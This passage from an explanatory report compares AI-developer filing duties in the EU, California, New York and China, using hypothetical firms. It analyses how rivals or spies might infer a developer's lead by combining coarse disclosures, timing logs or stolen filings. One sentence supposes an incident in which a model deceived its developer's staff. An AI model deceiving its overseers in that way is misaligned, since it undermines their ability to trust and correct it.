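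Both states will also publish anonymised annual reports on the incidents they have reviewed, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

### China

China's two filings both go to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, but have different deadlines. A company covered by the rules must file its generative AI service before launching it to the public. Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the algorithm filing is due within ten working days of the service's start. It includes the type of algorithm, the field in which the company uses it and a self-assessment.

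The regulator lists newly filed services about every two months. About two services complete their filings each day, judging by the notice for September and October 2026.

The lists identify services and the companies behind them, so they can show that a company is ready to offer something to the Chinese public. They don't give training compute, test results or risk assessments, so readers can't use them to judge how good a service is. They also leave out any model that a Chinese developer uses only in-house or offers only abroad. A filing date is a poor guide to when the developer finished the model, since the company may have waited months before filing or for the regulator's review.

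### Does anyone file under all four?

Probably no developer yet has to file in China, the EU, California and New York at once. The leading American laboratories fall under the EU's rules and the state laws, but they generally don't offer their services in mainland China, so they have nothing to file there. Chinese developers file at home and may also have to file in the EU, but California's and New York's laws apply to them only if they count as frontier developers.

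| Developer | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Yes, under the Code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes, but outside the Code | Probably | Probably | No |
| Mistral | Yes, under the Code | If above 10^26 | If above 10^26 | No |
| Alibaba | If it offers models there | If above 10^26 | If above 10^26 and active in the state | Yes |
| DeepSeek | If it offers models there | If above 10^26 | If above 10^26 and active in the state | Yes |

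A large Chinese company is the most likely to file under all four regimes. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it in Europe and New York, it would have to file nearly every document described here. A smaller Chinese company that passed 10^26 operations would have to give the two states only the short transparency report and incident reports.

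A Chinese model could face the EU's heavier duties even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission has broad scope to designate models whose impact or capabilities match those above the threshold. This could matter for developers such as DeepSeek, which became famous for building strong models cheaply.

The "yes" entries leave out some differences. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has not committed to sending the AI Office a forecast of its next risk tier or an update every six months. It must still demonstrate in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Even someone with every framework on file in Brussels might have nothing comparable from Meta.

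The gaps matter most for comparisons between the United States and China. California and New York may receive nothing from Chinese developers, and the Chinese regulator receives nothing from the leading American ones. Of these authorities, only the AI Office is likely to hold similar documents from both countries' developers, and only if the Chinese companies offer their models in the EU and comply.

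### One model's calendar

Suppose Larkfield trains another model in 2027, after New York's law has taken effect. It plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations on the same 100,000 chips and sell the model in Europe and the United States, but not in China. It has signed the EU's Code, and its disclosure statement is already on file in New York. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter and has no incidents to report.

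- On 11 January, Larkfield's board approves the training run. The company now knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so it has until 25 January to notify the Commission.
- On 1 February, training starts. The model passes 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26 after about four weeks.
- On 22 February, four weeks after the notification, Larkfield confirms a revised framework with a new forecast of when it will reach its third cyber tier. The AI Office must have it by 1 March. Larkfield has until 24 March to publish its changes under the state laws.
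- On 31 March, California and New York receive internal-use summaries about Larkfield's older models.
- On 28 April, training ends, and in May the company's engineers start using the model.
- On 30 June, the states receive the first summaries that could cover the new model.
- On 1 September, Larkfield releases the model. It publishes the transparency report and the summary of training content, and gives the AI Office the model report. If the AI Office allows a delay, the full model report can wait until 22 September.
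- On 30 September and 31 December, the states receive two more internal-use summaries.
- On 1 March 2028, six months after release, an updated model report is due, unless one of the exceptions applies.

The Commission therefore learns about the model more than seven months before the public can use it. The states may learn about it two months before release, but only if Larkfield has assessed the risks of using the model internally and mentions the model in the summary. The first hint of the model in the public documents might be in the revised framework in March.

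A Chinese developer releasing a model domestically on the same day would have a much simpler calendar. It would complete the service filing before 1 September and the algorithm filing by mid-September, and the regulator would list its service in a notice that autumn.

### The filings side by side

The table leaves out documents that an authority requests case by case. "EU Code" marks duties that only signatories have accepted.

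| Regime | Document | Main content | Trigger and deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notification | Evidence that the model meets the systemic-risk test | Two weeks after it does, or after it becomes known that it will | Commission |
| EU | Training-content summary | What the developer trained the model on | When the model goes on the market | Public |
| EU Code | Framework | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecast of the next tier | Confirmed within four weeks of notification and two weeks before sale; delivered within five business days | AI Office |
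| EU Code | Model report | Design, test results, case for release, six-month plans | By the time the model goes on the market; updates at least every six months, with exceptions | AI Office |
| EU Code | Incident report | Harm, causes, response | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California | Transparency report | Release date, uses, risk summaries | On or before release | Public |
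| California | Framework | Ten topics on managing catastrophic risk | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public |
| California | Internal-use summary | Assessed risks of the developer's own use | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Incident report | Date, reasons, short description | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
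| New York | The same four documents | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | Public, or Department of Financial Services |
| New York | Disclosure statement | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Before operating in the state; every two years or on a material change | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Audit report | Whether the developer followed the law's procedures | Yearly from 2028; published within 30 days of receipt | Public and state authorities |
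| China | Service filing | The generative AI service and its provider | Before public launch | Cyberspace Administration |
| China | Algorithm filing | Algorithm type, field of use, self-assessment | Ten working days after the service starts | Cyberspace Administration |

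## Which of these filings could an outsider obtain?

The filings that would help a rival most are generally the hardest to get. Anyone can read a transparency report on the developer's website, but the EU model report, which includes plans for the next six months, goes to the AI Office in confidence. An outsider might get a few other documents by asking for them, or from a second authority that has received a copy.

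| How an outsider could get them | Documents |
|---|---|
| Open to anyone | California and New York frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; EU training-content summaries; New York's list of large developers; Illinois audit summaries; China's lists of services |
| On request or through onward sharing | New York disclosure statements; incident reports that either state passes on; internal-use summaries that New York passes on |
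| Theft or leak | EU notifications, full frameworks and model reports; California's internal-use summaries; China's full filings; text that developers redact |

Onward sharing doesn't give a competitor any right to a document. It only puts copies in more offices, which mainly helps an intelligence service.

### What is actually online

A document that the law requires to be public may still be unpublished. The EU's duty to publish summaries of training content began in August 2025. Seven months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. They assessed five summaries from other developers, and four passed. An outsider could therefore have learned a fair amount about the training data of companies outside the leading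 group. The Commission couldn't fine developers until August 2026, so the leading ones may have published summaries since then.

Signatories of the EU Code must also publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information.

California and New York have almost identical redaction rules. A developer may remove text where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. Neither law requires the developer to show that text to the state.

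The explanation for a redaction can itself be a clue. Suppose Larkfield removes a paragraph about testing for cyberattacks and explains that the paragraph described a new method. Osmere now knows that Larkfield has a method worth hiding. Larkfield could write a vaguer explanation, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether the redaction was justified.

Redaction also does little to hide timing. Even if Larkfield had blacked out every technical sentence in its October safety plan, Osmere would still know that Larkfield had amended the plan and that a release usually follows soon after.

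### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, how many data points there are, and when the developer first used each dataset. The dates may reveal more than the sources about how far ahead a developer is, because they suggest when work on a model was under way. One company has argued in court that its competitors would learn too much from even this coarse disclosure.

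xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The law "hands competitors a roadmap", it argued, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It said its secrets included how much data it uses, where it gets the data and what its datasets contain, as MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026) reported. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

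Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. xAI said that many companies' datasets overlap and that the differences are valuable, but it didn't say that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Judge Tatel had criticised the government's case for hiding the detainees' names on much the same grounds.

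xAI did better on free speech. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, but he thought the evidence was too thin to show whether California had demanded more than it needed. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. An injunction requires a likelihood.

The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. xAI's boldest argument is that AB 2013 takes its secrets outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that such a claim fails if a disclosure only gives clues to a secret or reveals part of it. For example, a company could say that it filters its data without revealing its filtering rule.

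If Hattingh is right, this argument offers almost no protection against the mosaic effect, since each document in a mosaic provides only a clue. xAI also makes the more conventional argument that the law interferes with its property so much that it amounts to a taking. A court would weigh the economic damage, the law's public purpose and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Evidence about what rivals could infer would be relevant to the damage. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much damage.

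The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. In its reply brief, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is closer to a proper mosaic claim, because xAI specifies what competitors would learn and what they would do with it. California answers that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

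Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts worry the ruling could undo other transparency laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from the property argument because they let developers redact trade secrets. Redaction wouldn't necessarily help against the free-speech argument, which is about forcing a company to speak at all. But Judge Bernal distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government, so a ruling for xAI on free speech might endanger the public documents but not the confidential filings. Competitors would then lose some of their sources, but an intelligence service could still try to steal the confidential filings.

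### Can trade secrets swallow the disclosure?

xAI fears that disclosure rules reveal too much, but others fear that trade-secret exemptions will let developers withhold too much. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. Almost anything can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and benefits commercially from doing so. That could include a model's architecture, its training compute, a list of failed experiments, or even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a particular capability.

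That last example is lead information. Redacting it would make the mosaic harder to assemble, but the public may need to know about a dangerous capability. Hattingh describes a new safety test that competitors could copy as soon as they understood its basic premise. The developer could redact the whole test and still comply fully, leaving readers unable to judge whether the model was safe.

Companies could also redact text that isn't a trade secret, because nobody would check. The Illinois and Michigan drafts would have had an auditor review redactions, but Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to contest them. Two changes would help. One would forbid trade-secret redactions of anything the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The other would have developers submit their redactions to the state attorney general,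 who could challenge them. The laws that California and New York passed include neither change.

These rules may be harder to add later. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court held that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, given how the law had treated them in the past, even though nobody had promised it. AI developers who have spent years redacting freely could make the same argument.

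The current rules give a lot of leeway to any company worried about the mosaic effect. If Larkfield believes that a sentence that is harmless on its own would expose a trade secret when combined with Osmere's filings or a building permit, it can remove the sentence. It has to justify the removal only if the state investigates, whereas the CIA had to persuade a judge, even if a deferential one.

### Asking Brussels for a document

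Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must keep the data secure and delete them when they no longer need them. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

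A separate regulation from 2001 gives the public access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those that companies have sent them. Any EU citizen or resident, or any company with a registered office in the EU, can apply without giving a reason. So Osmere's European subsidiary could ask the Commission for Larkfield's model report.

An outsider who asked the European Commission for a company's model report would almost certainly not get what they asked for. The Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission should release the rest. But the EU's courts have let it presume that some categories of files are confidential, such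 as those from merger reviews, and it could argue that model reports should be treated the same way.

Osmere might do better to ask only for the date of Larkfield's latest notification, since the date reveals no technical information. The Commission might still call the date commercially sensitive, but a refusal that identified the notification would confirm that it exists. If Larkfield hadn't announced the model, the notification's existence could be more useful to know than anything else in it.

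### The states' exemptions

California's law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments, and reports from employees who warn the state about catastrophic risks from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption is in section 22757.13, which also restricts internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature said that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention competition as a reason.

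New York's exemption, in section 1422, appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts incident reports and reports of internal-use assessments made "pursuant to" section 1421, but section 1421 covers the documents developers must publish. The duty to file internal-use summaries is in section 1422. California's corresponding reference is correct, so New York probably copied the wording without updating the section number.

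Read literally, New York's exemption for internal-use summaries covers nothing, though the legislature could fix that by changing one digit. Until it does, someone could request the summaries on that basis. A court would probably reject the argument, because legislators don't usually write exemptions for documents that don't exist, and the same law requires the office to let developers submit their summaries "confidentially". However, New York's courts read exemptions narrowly and make the agency prove that they apply. If the special exemption failed, the office could still use the general one for trade secrets and for commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, but it would have to justify withholding each part of a summary.

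The ownership statement has no special exemption. Section 1428 keeps contact details out of the state's published list of developers but doesn't address the rest of the statement. Anyone could therefore request it, and to withhold any part, the office would need a reason under New York's general public-records law, such as an individual owner's privacy.

An observer would learn little about a model from a list of owners. But a developer has to file again after a material change, so an updated statement naming a new 5% owner could reveal an investment before the company announced it. The developer may use the money to buy more chips, but an observer would need other evidence to know how many or how soon.

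The same gap could affect any reporting duties that New York's office adds later. The exemption in section 1422 covers only incident reports and internal-use assessments, so a new kind of report would have no special protection unless the law changed.

### Who may pass a filing on?

California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. That permission doesn't cover internal-use summaries. When officials share a report, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

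New York's rules are looser, according to the State Senate's text of the law. The office may pass on both internal-use summaries and incident reports, and the law doesn't limit which "governmental entities" can receive them. The office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general where appropriate. It "may consider" the security risks, so an official who forwarded a summary without considering them wouldn't break that rule. The office must still take reasonable precautions to restrict access to internal-use reports.

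Any report that the office passes on is exempt from New York's public-records law. But a federal agency or another state that receives a copy would decide whether to release it under its own law, not New York's. A federal agency would probably withhold the report too, because the federal FOIA protects confidential commercial information.

Larkfield will probably send both states nearly the same summary. California's need-to-know rule protects only California's copy, so a spy can target whichever copy is easier to steal.

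Confidential information can also come out in a lawsuit. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) gives the example of Cruise, whose self-driving car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while reporting rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. The full story became public after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a judge allowed key claims to proceed after comparing Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record.

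A judge can order a developer to hand over its own copy of a filing even if the filing is exempt from public-records requests, although the judge can keep it sealed. This process is slow, so by the time a summary came out, it would be of very little use for judging which developer was ahead. A patient rival could still use it to learn how long a developer typically tests a model in-house before releasing it.

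### When someone breaks into the regulator

Hackers have broken into regulators' systems before. The closest parallel to a theft of AI filings is probably the 2016 breach of EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The hackers got in through the section companies used for test filings, some of which contained real, unannounced financial results.

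The SEC found the breach in 2016 but only learned in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen information. In 2019 it charged a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders, alleging that they had traded before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The companies were about to publish most of this information, so the thieves profited mainly from seeing it early. The charges covered only trades that the SEC could trace, so what else the hackers read is unknown.

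In January 2024 an intruder reached the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a portal run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to report their dangerous chemicals, weaknesses and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but it couldn't rule out unauthorised access and warned the people and companies affected that June. The programme's legal authority had expired in summer 2023, but the portal still held the data, which is a good argument for the EU's duty to delete.

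A secure portal doesn't help much if officials discuss the filings by email. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, told Congress about a major breach of its email system. The intruders had read messages containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

On 30 January 2026, the European Commission, which receives AI filings, found traces of an attack on its system for managing staff mobile devices. It said the attackers might have obtained some employees' names and phone numbers, but that it had found no sign that the devices were compromised. Such a leak is much less serious than the theft of a model report, though the phone numbers would help someone trying to trick officials.

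No theft of frontier AI filings from the AI Office or California seems to have become public, and New York's reporting duties haven't begun. This is only weak reassurance, because a theft in late 2026 might not come to light until well into 2027. The SEC didn't realise what its breach might have been used for until the year after it happened, and CISA took about five months to notify the companies.

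A thief could also steal from Larkfield directly, since it has copies of all its filings and must keep for five years the text it redacted. But a break-in there would mostly reveal Larkfield's own position. The AI Office may hold model reports on the same topics from Larkfield, Osmere and several of their rivals, and a thief who got into its files could compare the reports directly.

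## How can coarse facts add up to a precise estimate?

Someone who stole every model report could compare them directly. Most observers will have much less, perhaps a three-month period from one authority and a threshold from another. How precisely they can estimate depends less on how many coarse facts they have than on whether each fact rules out possibilities that the others leave open. The numbers in the three worked examples below are invented.

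### Cells and common refinements

A coarse disclosure divides the possibilities into cells and places the truth in one of them. "More than 10^26 FLOP" divides training runs into two cells, those above that threshold and those at or below it. "In the second quarter" divides a year into four cells.

If two such disclosures concern the same fact, the truth must lie where their cells overlap. If one document gives April to June and another gives May to July, the date is in May or June. The non-empty overlaps A ∩ B, where A is a cell of division P and B is a cell of division Q, form a finer division called the common refinement of P and Q.

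The model comes from economics. *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann, 1976) describes a person's information as a division of the possible states of the world, and *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) uses the same model to study how pieces of information interact. Both papers call the combination of two divisions their "coarsest common refinement", because it is the least fine division that is at least as fine as both originals. An observer who knows two coarse facts can therefore narrow the possibilities to their overlap, but needs a third fact or a guess to narrow them further.

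### Example 1: two calendars

Suppose Larkfield finishes training a model sometime in a given year, and an observer considers every moment of that year equally likely. One authority's records show the three-month period in which training finished, with periods starting in January, April, July and October. A second authority's records also show a three-month period, but its periods start a month later.

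| First authority | Second authority | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | November–January | January |
| January–March | February–April | February–March |
| April–June | February–April | April |
| April–June | May–July | May–June |

The pattern repeats from July, so the two records together divide the year into four one-month cells and four two-month cells. The date has a one-in-three chance of falling in a one-month cell and otherwise falls in a two-month cell, so the expected width is (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 2), or about 1.67 months. The first record alone gives 3 months, and the second alone gives an average of 2.67, because the ends of the year cut two of its periods short. The combination therefore passes the single-document test against either record.

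The same gain can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of four equal quarters takes two such questions, so the first record gives 2 bits. In general, a cell that covers a fraction p of the year gives log2(1/p) bits, which is about 3.58 for one month and 2.58 for two. Together, the two records give an average of (1/3 × 3.58) + (2/3 × 2.58), or about 2.92 bits, which is 0.92 bits more than the first record alone.

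The gain in precision depends on how far apart the calendars start. If two quarterly calendars started a month and a half apart, their records would always narrow the date to a 1.5-month window, the shortest that two such calendars can guarantee. Three quarterly calendars starting a month apart would narrow it to one month. If the periods coincide, more records don't narrow the date any further.

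The closest real equivalent is the internal-use summaries, and their periods are quite likely to coincide. California and New York both ask for them every three months by default, and Larkfield sends both on the same day. A thief who already had one copy would gain nothing from the other. If Larkfield sent them on different schedules, it could reveal up to one more bit of information for no benefit, assuming the summaries mention the milestone at all.

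The records must also refer to the same event. Suppose Larkfield finishes training on 20 April and its staff start using the model on 5 May. If the first authority records the end of training and the second records the first use, the observer sees April to June and May to July and concludes that training ended in May or June, which is wrong even though both records are accurate. If training had ended on 20 March instead, the two periods wouldn't have overlapped, and the observer would have noticed a problem.

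### Facts that are useless apart

Each record in Example 1 is useful on its own, but some facts are useful only together. Suppose Larkfield and Osmere each reach a milestone in either the first or the second half of the year, independently and with equal odds. An observer wants to know whether they reached it in the same half. Knowing only Larkfield's half doesn't help, because Osmere is equally likely to match it or not, and the same is true of knowing only Osmere's. Knowing both gives the observer the answer, which is 1 bit of information, although each fact alone provides 0 bits.

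Lead information is always a comparison between developers, so this pattern should turn up fairly often. An official who checked two companies' filings separately would find nothing in either about who was ahead.

Chen and Waggoner call pieces of information complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because someone who has seen one has less use for the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

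Which of these applies depends on the decision the observer faces. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *All Substitution Is Local* that consulting one source can reduce the expected value of a second only if the first could change the decision by itself. Otherwise, consulting the first either raises the second's expected value or leaves it unchanged.

In one numerical example, a decision-maker has a safe option and two specialised ones. On its own, the first source has no value, because the safe option stays best whatever the source shows. But consulting it first raises the value of the second source from 3/44 to 15/176, a 25% increase. The first source often makes one possibility less likely, which leaves the decision-maker choosing mainly between two possibilities that the second source can help tell apart. In another case, both sources bear on the same choice between the two specialised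 options, and consulting the first lowers the value of the second from 5/2 to 3/32.

This undermines a natural defence of an AI disclosure rule, that no rival would change its plans because of the filing. A filing that changes no plans by itself can still make the next one more useful. But two filings that both help Osmere decide whether to launch earlier may be partly redundant, even if they contain quite different facts.

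### Example 2: two thresholds

Suppose Osmere learns that Larkfield notified the European Commission about a model 120 days before releasing it, but not what the notification said. Under the Commission's text of Article 52, Larkfield had at most two weeks to notify after the model passed 10^25 FLOP, so the model crossed that threshold at most 134 days before release. Larkfield's transparency report identifies the model as a frontier model under Californian law, so its training used more than 10^26 FLOP.

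Larkfield therefore performed at least 9 × 10^25 operations in at most 134 days, or about 6.7 × 10^23 a day and 7.8 × 10^18 a second. Osmere has used two round numbers and two dates to estimate that its rival needed the equivalent of about 19,400 chips running without a break, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

Osmere's estimate is only a lower bound, because "more than 10^26" has no upper limit and the 134 days include any time Larkfield spent testing the model after training it. The same facts would fit if Larkfield's 100,000 chips performed 3 × 10^26 operations in 87 days, which they could do, leaving more than a month for testing. The estimate rules out only some small clusters, which Osmere probably never suspected Larkfield of using.

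Chip performance adds more uncertainty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Osmere solves the formula for N. The guidelines give the peak speed of the H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion operations a second, so using 4 × 10^14 means assuming that Larkfield achieves about 40% of it. The lower bound falls to 15,700 chips if Larkfield achieves 50% and rises to 26,200 if it achieves 30%.

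The calculation cannot date the training run if Larkfield notified the Commission in advance, as expected under the guidelines. In Larkfield's 2027 calendar, the notification is due a week before training starts and 219 days before release. The same arithmetic then gives about 11,200 chips, roughly a ninth of the real number. This is still a valid lower bound, because the model passed the threshold after the notification, but it is too low to be useful.

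An upper bound could be wrong if Larkfield notified early. Suppose Osmere has heard that the run used no more than 3 × 10^26 operations. It might reason that the model passed 10^25 at least 120 days before release, so Larkfield averaged at most 2.4 × 10^24 operations a day from then on. But if the notification was early, the model may have passed 10^25 only 100 days before release, and the true average could be higher than Osmere's maximum. A late notification could instead make the lower bound wrong, since the model could have passed 10^25 well before the 134 days began.

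An intelligence service that stole the notification wouldn't need to combine coarse facts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and the method of estimation. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a figure of 3.0 × 10^26 could mean anything between 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26. That estimate is much more precise than anything Osmere can get from the thresholds, but it comes from one document, so it's an ordinary leak and not a mosaic effect.

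### Example 3: two totals

Subtracting one total from another can reveal something that neither reveals alone. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's healthcare and can see how many of them are receiving cancer treatment. The number alone identifies nobody, but if it goes up on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that the employee is being treated for cancer.

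California and New York will both publish annual reports with anonymised information about safety incidents. Suppose that in January 2028 California reports seven incidents and New York six. The two laws define an incident in almost the same words, but according to the New York State Senate's text, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The difference suggests that six incidents appear in both reports and that the seventh involved a model with no connection to New York.

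A model sold nationwide would have a connection to New York, so the seventh incident probably involved an unreleased model. If Larkfield is the only frontier developer with no offices or data centres in New York, Osmere has linked the anonymous incident to Larkfield and learned that Larkfield has an unreleased model.

But the totals don't show that New York's six incidents are all among California's seven. If k incidents appear in both reports, 7 − k appear only in California's and 6 − k only in New York's. The difference is 1 for every k from 0 to 6, so California's report could contain anywhere from one to seven incidents that New York's doesn't.

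Even if all six of New York's incidents appear in California's report, timing alone could explain the seventh. Both states count the incidents they have reviewed since the last report, which may not be the ones that happened that year. Suppose Larkfield discovered an incident on 20 December 2026. Larkfield had until 4 January 2027 to report it to California, which could then count it in the 2027 total. New York's law wasn't yet in force on 20 December, so New York may have no record of the incident. At the end of 2027, the states' different reporting deadlines could lead New York to count an incident in its 2027 total and California to count the same incident in its 2028 total.

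The states may also count different things. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, and New York's law has no matching clause. If California included such a voluntary report, it could be the seventh. Both offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so one might count an incident that the other ignored.

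Federal reporting rules could complicate the totals further, because each state may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own. A developer that did so would no longer have to file with California but would still have to send New York a copy of the report. An incident could then appear only in New York's total and might cancel out one that appeared only in California's.

The offices must publish "anonymized and aggregated information" and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Neither law requires an exact count, so an office might report a number as "fewer than ten".

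The employer's subtraction works because it compares the same count of the same people on two known dates. The closest equivalent in AI would be a single office that kept a running public total of its incidents. If the total rose the day after a data centre unexpectedly shut down, readers could draw a conclusion without New York's figure.

### Finding one incident in several reports

An observer may also recognise the same event in different sets of records. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the hypothetical example of two hospitals that publish patient records without names. Each hospital blurs ages and postcodes so that every patient looks the same as several others. An employer knows that Alice is 28, where she lives, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Her details match four records at one hospital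 and six at the other, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that Alice has it.

Ganta and colleagues ran this attack on two census databases and found that it worked against the standard kind of blurring and several improved versions. Each hospital in their example had met its own standards by protecting Alice against someone who could see only that hospital's records.

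The attack is another common refinement, with diagnoses in place of dates. It works only if the records give the sensitive fact exactly and the observer can tell which group of records the target belongs to. The states' annual reports may well meet neither condition, because the offices can merge incidents into broad totals. Confidential incident reports are much easier to match because they contain dates and descriptions.

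Even the times of filing can be informative. Suppose a thief has a log of when three authorities received reports about a serious security breach at Larkfield, but not the reports themselves. Each deadline limits when Larkfield could have learned of the incident:

| Authority | Received | Deadline | When Larkfield learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 May | 15 days | 20 April–5 May |
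| New York | 6 May | 72 hours | 3–6 May |
| AI Office | 8 May | 5 days | 3–8 May |
| All three | | | 3–5 May |

New York's short deadline sets the earliest possible date, and California's report sets the latest because it arrived first. The AI Office's date doesn't narrow the range further. However, the three deadlines start from slightly different moments, and a gap of a day or two between those moments would be as large as the range the thief has calculated.

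Which authorities Larkfield notified is also a clue. If Larkfield had reported the breach only to the AI Office, the thief could guess that someone had copied the model's weights without hurting anyone, because the states don't treat such copying as an incident. Reports to all three authorities suggest something worse, or an attack in which the model deceived Larkfield's staff.

If the thief also gets the reports, the dates no longer matter, because the reports contain them. Linking the reports would then be useful mainly for combining details that only one of them includes. The states ask whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and the EU report names the model and describes the chain of events. Together, the reports could show which unreleased model Larkfield's staff were using in early May.

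### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

The computer scientists Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved a much stronger result about combining inexact answers in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. They considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people. Each bit, labelled d_1 to d_n, is either 0 or 1 and might record whether that person has a disease. An outsider can choose any group of people, q, and ask how many have a 1. The true answer is the sum of d_i for every person i in q, but the database's owner adds an error to each answer to protect people's privacy.

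Dinur and Nissim showed that the errors must be at least on the order of √n to prevent an outsider with ordinary computing power from recovering almost the whole database. According to *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), on the order of n log n random questions are enough for such a recovery.

For 10,000 people, √n is 100. An error of five or ten in each answer is too small to protect the data, even though it looks reasonable for a count of 5,000, the size of a typical random group. The number of questions would be roughly 92,000, ignoring a constant that the formula leaves out.

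Suppose an outsider guesses the contents of a database of n people and is wrong about a large share of them. In a random group, some of the mistakes make the guessed count too high and others make it too low, so they partly cancel. The guessed count is still typically off by something on the order of √n. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than that, they can't keep hiding the discrepancy, so enough random questions will rule out every guess that is badly wrong.

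This theorem doesn't apply directly to AI filings. A safety framework is prose, and nobody has an agreed way to turn a paragraph about safeguards into a sum of bits. Rivals also can't choose the questions, and they get few answers. Larkfield's 2027 calendar contains about 15 documents in 14 months, several of them near-copies. The theorem also assumes a limit on each error and a database that stays the same, but a developer's position changes between filings. Even with an ordinary database, an outsider can't always find a unique answer. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that many different sets of records may fit the same published statistics.

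The theorem is still a good reason not to rely on blurring alone. It would become directly relevant if regulators collected a precise number from every developer and gave slightly inaccurate answers to thousands of questions about the results.

### When privacy losses add up

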